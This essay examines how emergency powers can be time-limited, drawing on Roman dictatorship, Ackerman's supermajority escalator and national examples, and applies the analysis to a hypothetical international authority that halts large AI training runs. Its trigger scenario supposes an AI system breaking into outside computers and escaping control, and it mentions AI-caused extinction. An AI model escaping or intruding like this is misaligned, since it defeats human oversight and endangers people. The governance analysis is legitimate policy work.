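The starting risk from AI has the largest effect on the result. With the other numbers unchanged, the authority is worthwhile if that risk is above about 8.3 per cent. This explains much of the disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Thiel, who differ over how dangerous AI is. They could agree about the danger of tyranny and still reach opposite conclusions.

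Evidence about that starting risk is thin. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed nearly 2,800 AI researchers in 2023, and their median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Many gave much higher or lower figures, and expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects.

Evidence about tyranny is even thinner, because no world government has ever existed. Caplan's 5 per cent estimate covers a thousand years, or about half a per cent per century if spread evenly, so comparing it directly with an estimate of AI risk for this century would greatly exaggerate the danger of tyranny. His figure also doesn't measure how much an authority limited to AI would add to that danger, which is what we would need to know to compare the two risks.

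No one knows how well an authority would work, either, because nobody has tried to stop a technology that so many companies want and that keeps getting cheaper. The authority's designers could do more to change the added risk of tyranny than they could to change any other input. If they kept the risk of tyranny to 5 per cent instead of 8, the authority would cut the risk of extinction by 6 percentage points and raise the risk of tyranny by 2. Even someone who thought lasting tyranny twice as bad as extinction would then have reason to support it.

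## Could limits be set before a crisis comes?

Governments can write limits on emergency powers in advance, and most have done so. In their report for the International Law Association, Binder and colleagues cite a database in which 166 of 180 national constitutions had emergency rules in 2021. Such rules restrain some governments, but others ignore them or use laws the rules don't cover. An international authority would be harder to restrain, because the countries that build the most advanced AI are also the ones best able to ignore its rules.

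### The main devices

| Device | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate declaration | One body declares the emergency and another uses the powers | One body controls the other |
| Expiry date, or sunset clause | The powers lapse on a set day unless someone renews them | Renewal becomes routine |
| Rising majorities | Each renewal takes more votes than the last | The government uses an ordinary law instead |
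| Protected rights | Some rights stay in force whatever happens | Officials deny that their conduct violates the right |
| Court review | Judges can strike down the declaration or particular measures | Judges defer, or the government replaces them |
| Narrow mandate | The body may use only named powers against a named danger | Officials stretch the definitions |
| Right to withdraw | A member can leave the body | Other members threaten it if it does |

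The Roman Republic combined the first two. In a crisis the Senate could ask the consuls, the two chief executives, to appoint a dictator. A consul couldn't appoint himself, so he had reason to resist the request unless the danger was real. The dictator's term lasted at most six months and couldn't be renewed. About ninety men held the office over three centuries, and none overstayed. Sulla and Julius Caesar, each backed by an army, later revived the title without the time limit.

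### Ackerman's escalator

Bruce Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, adapted the Roman idea to modern democracies. Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, expected more attacks like those of 11 September 2001 and feared that each would lead to another repressive law that stayed in force. He wanted governments to have strong powers for a short time, including the power to detain people on suspicion, and proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator" to make sure the time was short:

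1. The executive declares the emergency and acts alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature isn't in session.
2. A simple majority of the legislature can then continue it for two or three months.
3. Another two months takes 60 per cent of the votes.
4. The next two months take 70 per cent.
5. Every later extension takes 80 per cent.

In a legislature of 100 members, 50 could end the emergency at the first vote, 41 at the second, 31 at the third and 21 after that. Ackerman thinks a modern society is too divided to sustain 80 per cent support for long unless attacks continue. The executive will soon need its opponents' votes, so it has a reason to use its powers mildly from the start. Legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it once, while the public is frightened, and oppose it later without seeming weak. After an emergency ends, the majority needed to declare a new one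 falls by the same steps, so a government can't let the old one lapse and start again the next day with a bare majority.

The scheme also gives opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. Otherwise the executive could win votes by hiding its mistakes. Only an actual attack can trigger the emergency powers. Ackerman rejects "clear and present danger" as a test because security services always describe threats as serious, in secret reports that nobody else can check.

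He concedes that officials might use an elaborate emergency system to declare too many emergencies, and that no legal design would survive constant attacks. People who agree with Posner and Vermeule that emergency powers usually decay without such a system will see less need for one.

South Africa's constitution has a short version of Ackerman's escalator. A simple majority can approve an emergency and extend it once, for up to three months, but later extensions need a 60 per cent majority. When Ackerman wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, enough to pass every extension alone. During Covid-19 the government bypassed these provisions by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law, which let a minister extend the measures month by month. The government kept it in place for two years.

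### Do the limits hold?

Expiry dates often fail when renewal is easy. An Israeli state of emergency can last no more than a year, but a simple majority in parliament can renew it, and the country has been in one since 1948. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, so the person who uses the powers also decides whether to keep them. Every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the emergency Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, had a four-year limit. A parliament of Nazis renewed it twice, and Hitler then extended it himself.

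Binder and colleagues list other emergencies that lasted for decades, including Syria's, from 1963 to 2011, and one in Ireland that ended only in 1995. *Permanent Emergency*, which compares France and Israel, concludes that the hard part is designing a credible way to force an emergency to end.

The effects of an emergency can outlast it, even when it ends on time. In November 2014 Nigeria's House of Representatives refused to extend the emergency in three states where the army was fighting Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group, but the army's daily operations hardly changed. Turkey ended its emergency in 2018, two years after the attempted coup, but the decrees issued under it had made about 1,000 permanent changes to national laws.

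Human rights treaties add limits that a government can't remove by a vote. Under the main UN treaty, a state may suspend some rights only if an emergency threatens the life of the nation, and only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend others, such as the right not to be tortured. After 11 September the United States argued that its harsh interrogation methods weren't torture, rather than claiming a right to torture prisoners. The UN's Committee Against Torture rejected that argument.

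National courts rarely deny that an emergency exists, but they do strike down particular measures. After 11 September, Britain's highest court accepted that the country faced an emergency but ruled that detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial was disproportionate. Neither the UN Human Rights Committee nor the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has ever found a measure justified under its treaty's emergency clause.

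The European Court of Human Rights has traditionally been more lenient. In 1988 it ruled that Britain had violated the right of terrorism suspects in Northern Ireland to be brought promptly before a judge. Britain then formally suspended that right and won a similar case in 1993. The court has become stricter since.

Governments also avoid scrutiny by not reporting their emergencies. During Covid-19, 107 states declared an emergency at home, but only 31 notified an international treaty body. Binder and colleagues recommend that, before declaring an emergency, a government publish an assessment of whether ordinary law would be enough. They also want notices to include an end date, and treaty bodies to ask every state about undeclared emergencies. These steps would make abuses easier to see, though none of them carries a penalty.

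The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied emergency rules in many countries to see whether they work. For *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018), they built an index from six elements of each constitution's emergency rules. They later looked at natural disasters, which no government can stage. In *Emergencies* (2022), they found that more people died in disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive more advantages. They hadn't expected this, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

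This is a correlation, and a badly run country may both give its president wide powers and have houses that collapse easily. Presidential democracies also saved more lives than parliamentary ones, so a strong executive can't be the whole problem. But the finding is evidence against the common assumption that a government needs wide discretion to save lives.

Other results from Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest that limits work best when a government's survival isn't at stake. They report that governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters when declaring one is easy, but that ease doesn't have this effect after political turmoil. In turmoil, leaders seem to declare one however hard it is. Yet *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018) suggests that constitutions constrain even military coup governments.

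In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, about one in seven. Unlawful declarations were more common in autocracies and after political turmoil. Among emergencies over domestic events, unlawful declarations were also more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency, which is a reason to keep an international authority's mandate narrow.

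### Why limits are harder to set internationally

A national legislature can claim to represent the people who elected it, but an international assembly represents governments. Two-thirds of the UN's member states could together have less than a tenth of the world's people, so a vote by a large majority of states may not show broad public support. Ackerman's scheme also depends on opposition parties, which expose abuses partly because they hope to win the next election. A state that loses a vote in an international body has no next election to win, and it may need trade or aid from the states that won.

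Few courts could review the authority's decisions. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that accept its jurisdiction, and of the Security Council's five permanent members, only the United Kingdom accepts it for disputes in general. Companies can't sue there. In 1992 the court refused Libya an interim order against American and British pressure over the Lockerbie bombing, because the Security Council had by then backed the two countries' demands. In the Kadi case, though, European judges could stop the Council's sanctions from taking effect in Europe.

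Great powers can also exempt themselves. In 2002 the United States threatened to veto peacekeeping missions unless the Security Council shielded American personnel from the new International Criminal Court. The Council agreed, but only for twelve months at a time, and renewed the exemption once. In 2004, after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the United States couldn't get enough votes for another renewal, and the exemption lapsed.

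An expiry date can be a stronger limit in the Security Council than in a national parliament, where the government usually has a majority. Renewing a Council measure takes nine of fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it. The drawback is that one permanent member can also end a measure that is still needed.

### Chatham House's recommendations for AI

In their paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend four main preparations for an AI disaster.

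- **Treaties drafted in advance.** Governments would settle the scope, duties and enforcement of an agreement while nothing is urgent, and leave adoption for later. An American-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, was ready years before governments agreed on limits in Kigali in 2016.
- **Agreed red lines.** These would define unacceptable risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. Crossing one would start a set procedure, for example a duty to report the threat.
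- **Defined triggers.** National emergency powers would begin automatically under stated conditions. A government could then demand data from companies and temporarily restrict what they do.
- **Crisis mandates for AI safety institutes.** These government bodies now mostly test systems and advise. They would get a formal role in a crisis, more money, and joint response teams with allied countries.

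They also want developers to build shutdown switches into their systems. They call the whole approach "second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree on rules without a disaster.

The national powers would be subject to scrutiny, transparency and limits set by courts. But the recommendations don't specify how long the powers should last or what vote would renew them, and those rules have mattered a great deal in practice. Somebody also has to decide that a trigger's condition exists, so the trigger isn't fully automatic. If a safety institute made that decision and ran the response, it would combine two roles that the Romans kept separate.

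### Does preparation prevent abuse or help it?

Drafting limits before a crisis would help if governments would otherwise improvise during one. Resolution 1373, which the Security Council wrote in haste after the 2001 attacks, has no end date. If governments had already agreed on a text with a time limit and a review procedure, the Council might have used it. People who distrust a proposed power also have far more influence over its wording in calm times than just after a disaster.

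The opposite worry is that a plan made in advance serves whoever holds office when the crisis comes. Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution, which was meant to protect the republic, let the president rule by decree in an emergency and let parliament cancel any decree by majority vote. When parliament did so in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it and issued the decree again. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire at the parliament building, Hitler's government used Article 48 to suspend civil liberties, which stayed suspended until 1945.

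Neither example is conclusive, because much depends on whether governments must adopt the limits and the powers together. One Chatham House suggestion, from Wilkinson and colleagues, is to make the treaties modular, so that governments can pick the parts that suit the crisis. This is risky because frightened governments might adopt the part on enforcement and leave out court review. It would be safer to put expiry and review in the fixed core, so that no one could adopt the powers without them. Governments could still write a new text in the crisis, but they would have to defend dropping limits they had already accepted.

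### A 60-day halt, step by step

In a hypothetical example, an AI authority has fifty member countries, including the United States and China. A clause lets it halt all training runs above 10^25 operations for 60 days if an AI system has broken into outside computers and its developer can't show that the system has stopped. The clause bars it from restricting existing models, searching homes or punishing criticism.

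A panel of seven scientists decides whether this has happened, and the director can't appoint or dismiss them. The director carries out the halt but can't declare it. Renewing the halt requires the vote percentages that Ackerman proposed.

| Day | Step | Votes needed, out of 50 | Members who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Five of the seven scientists declare the emergency, and the director orders the halt | None | None |
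| 7 | Members confirm the halt, or it lapses | 26 | 25 |
| 60 | First renewal, for 60 days | 30 | 21 |
| 120 | Second renewal, for 60 days | 35 | 16 |
| 180 | Third renewal, and every 60 days afterwards | 40 | 11 |

Any member or affected company can go to a special court, which must rule within 21 days. The judges see the panel's evidence and can end the halt if the evidence is too weak, or exempt a particular run. When the halt expires, companies may resume without asking permission, and the authority deletes the data it collected from them. A country that voted against the halt then chairs a public inquiry.

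The voting rule is weaker than it looks because very few countries host training runs of this size. Forty members could keep renewing the halt and lose little themselves, perhaps to let their own companies catch up. Ackerman's rising majorities protect a minority within a country because it gets harder to win over enough legislators, but they might not protect the United States and China at all. Those two would probably demand a veto over renewal, which would let either one end a halt that everyone else thought necessary.

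Members could also avoid the rising vote requirement by starting a new halt instead of renewing the old one. If each new incident allowed a new halt with 26 votes, a run of incidents like those of 2026 could keep training stopped for years without supporters ever needing 30 votes. Ackerman's rule about new emergencies would prevent this. For example, if a renewal failed to get the required 35 votes, a new halt the next week would also need 35.

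A rival government could abuse the trigger by provoking a break-in, and a developer could abuse it by hiding one. The clause also takes effect only after an AI system has escaped. Ackerman could require an actual attack because a country survives a terrorist attack and can respond to it. People who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone would say the first real trigger might come too late. The panel could act on worrying test results instead, but most members would then have to trust evidence they couldn't check.

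Companies could get around a temporary halt on large AI training runs by splitting one run into several smaller ones. Governments might claim that the halt doesn't cover military projects, which would let the armed forces train systems that nobody else could. And after the halt expired, a national government could continue it under its own law, as Turkey kept many of its emergency measures after its state of emergency ended.

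The right to withdraw needs a notice period. With six months' notice, a country that objected on the first day could leave at about the time renewal starts to require 40 votes. If the notice were much shorter, a country with a large AI industry could leave as soon as a halt began. But any notice period would bind Brazil more firmly than the United States or China.
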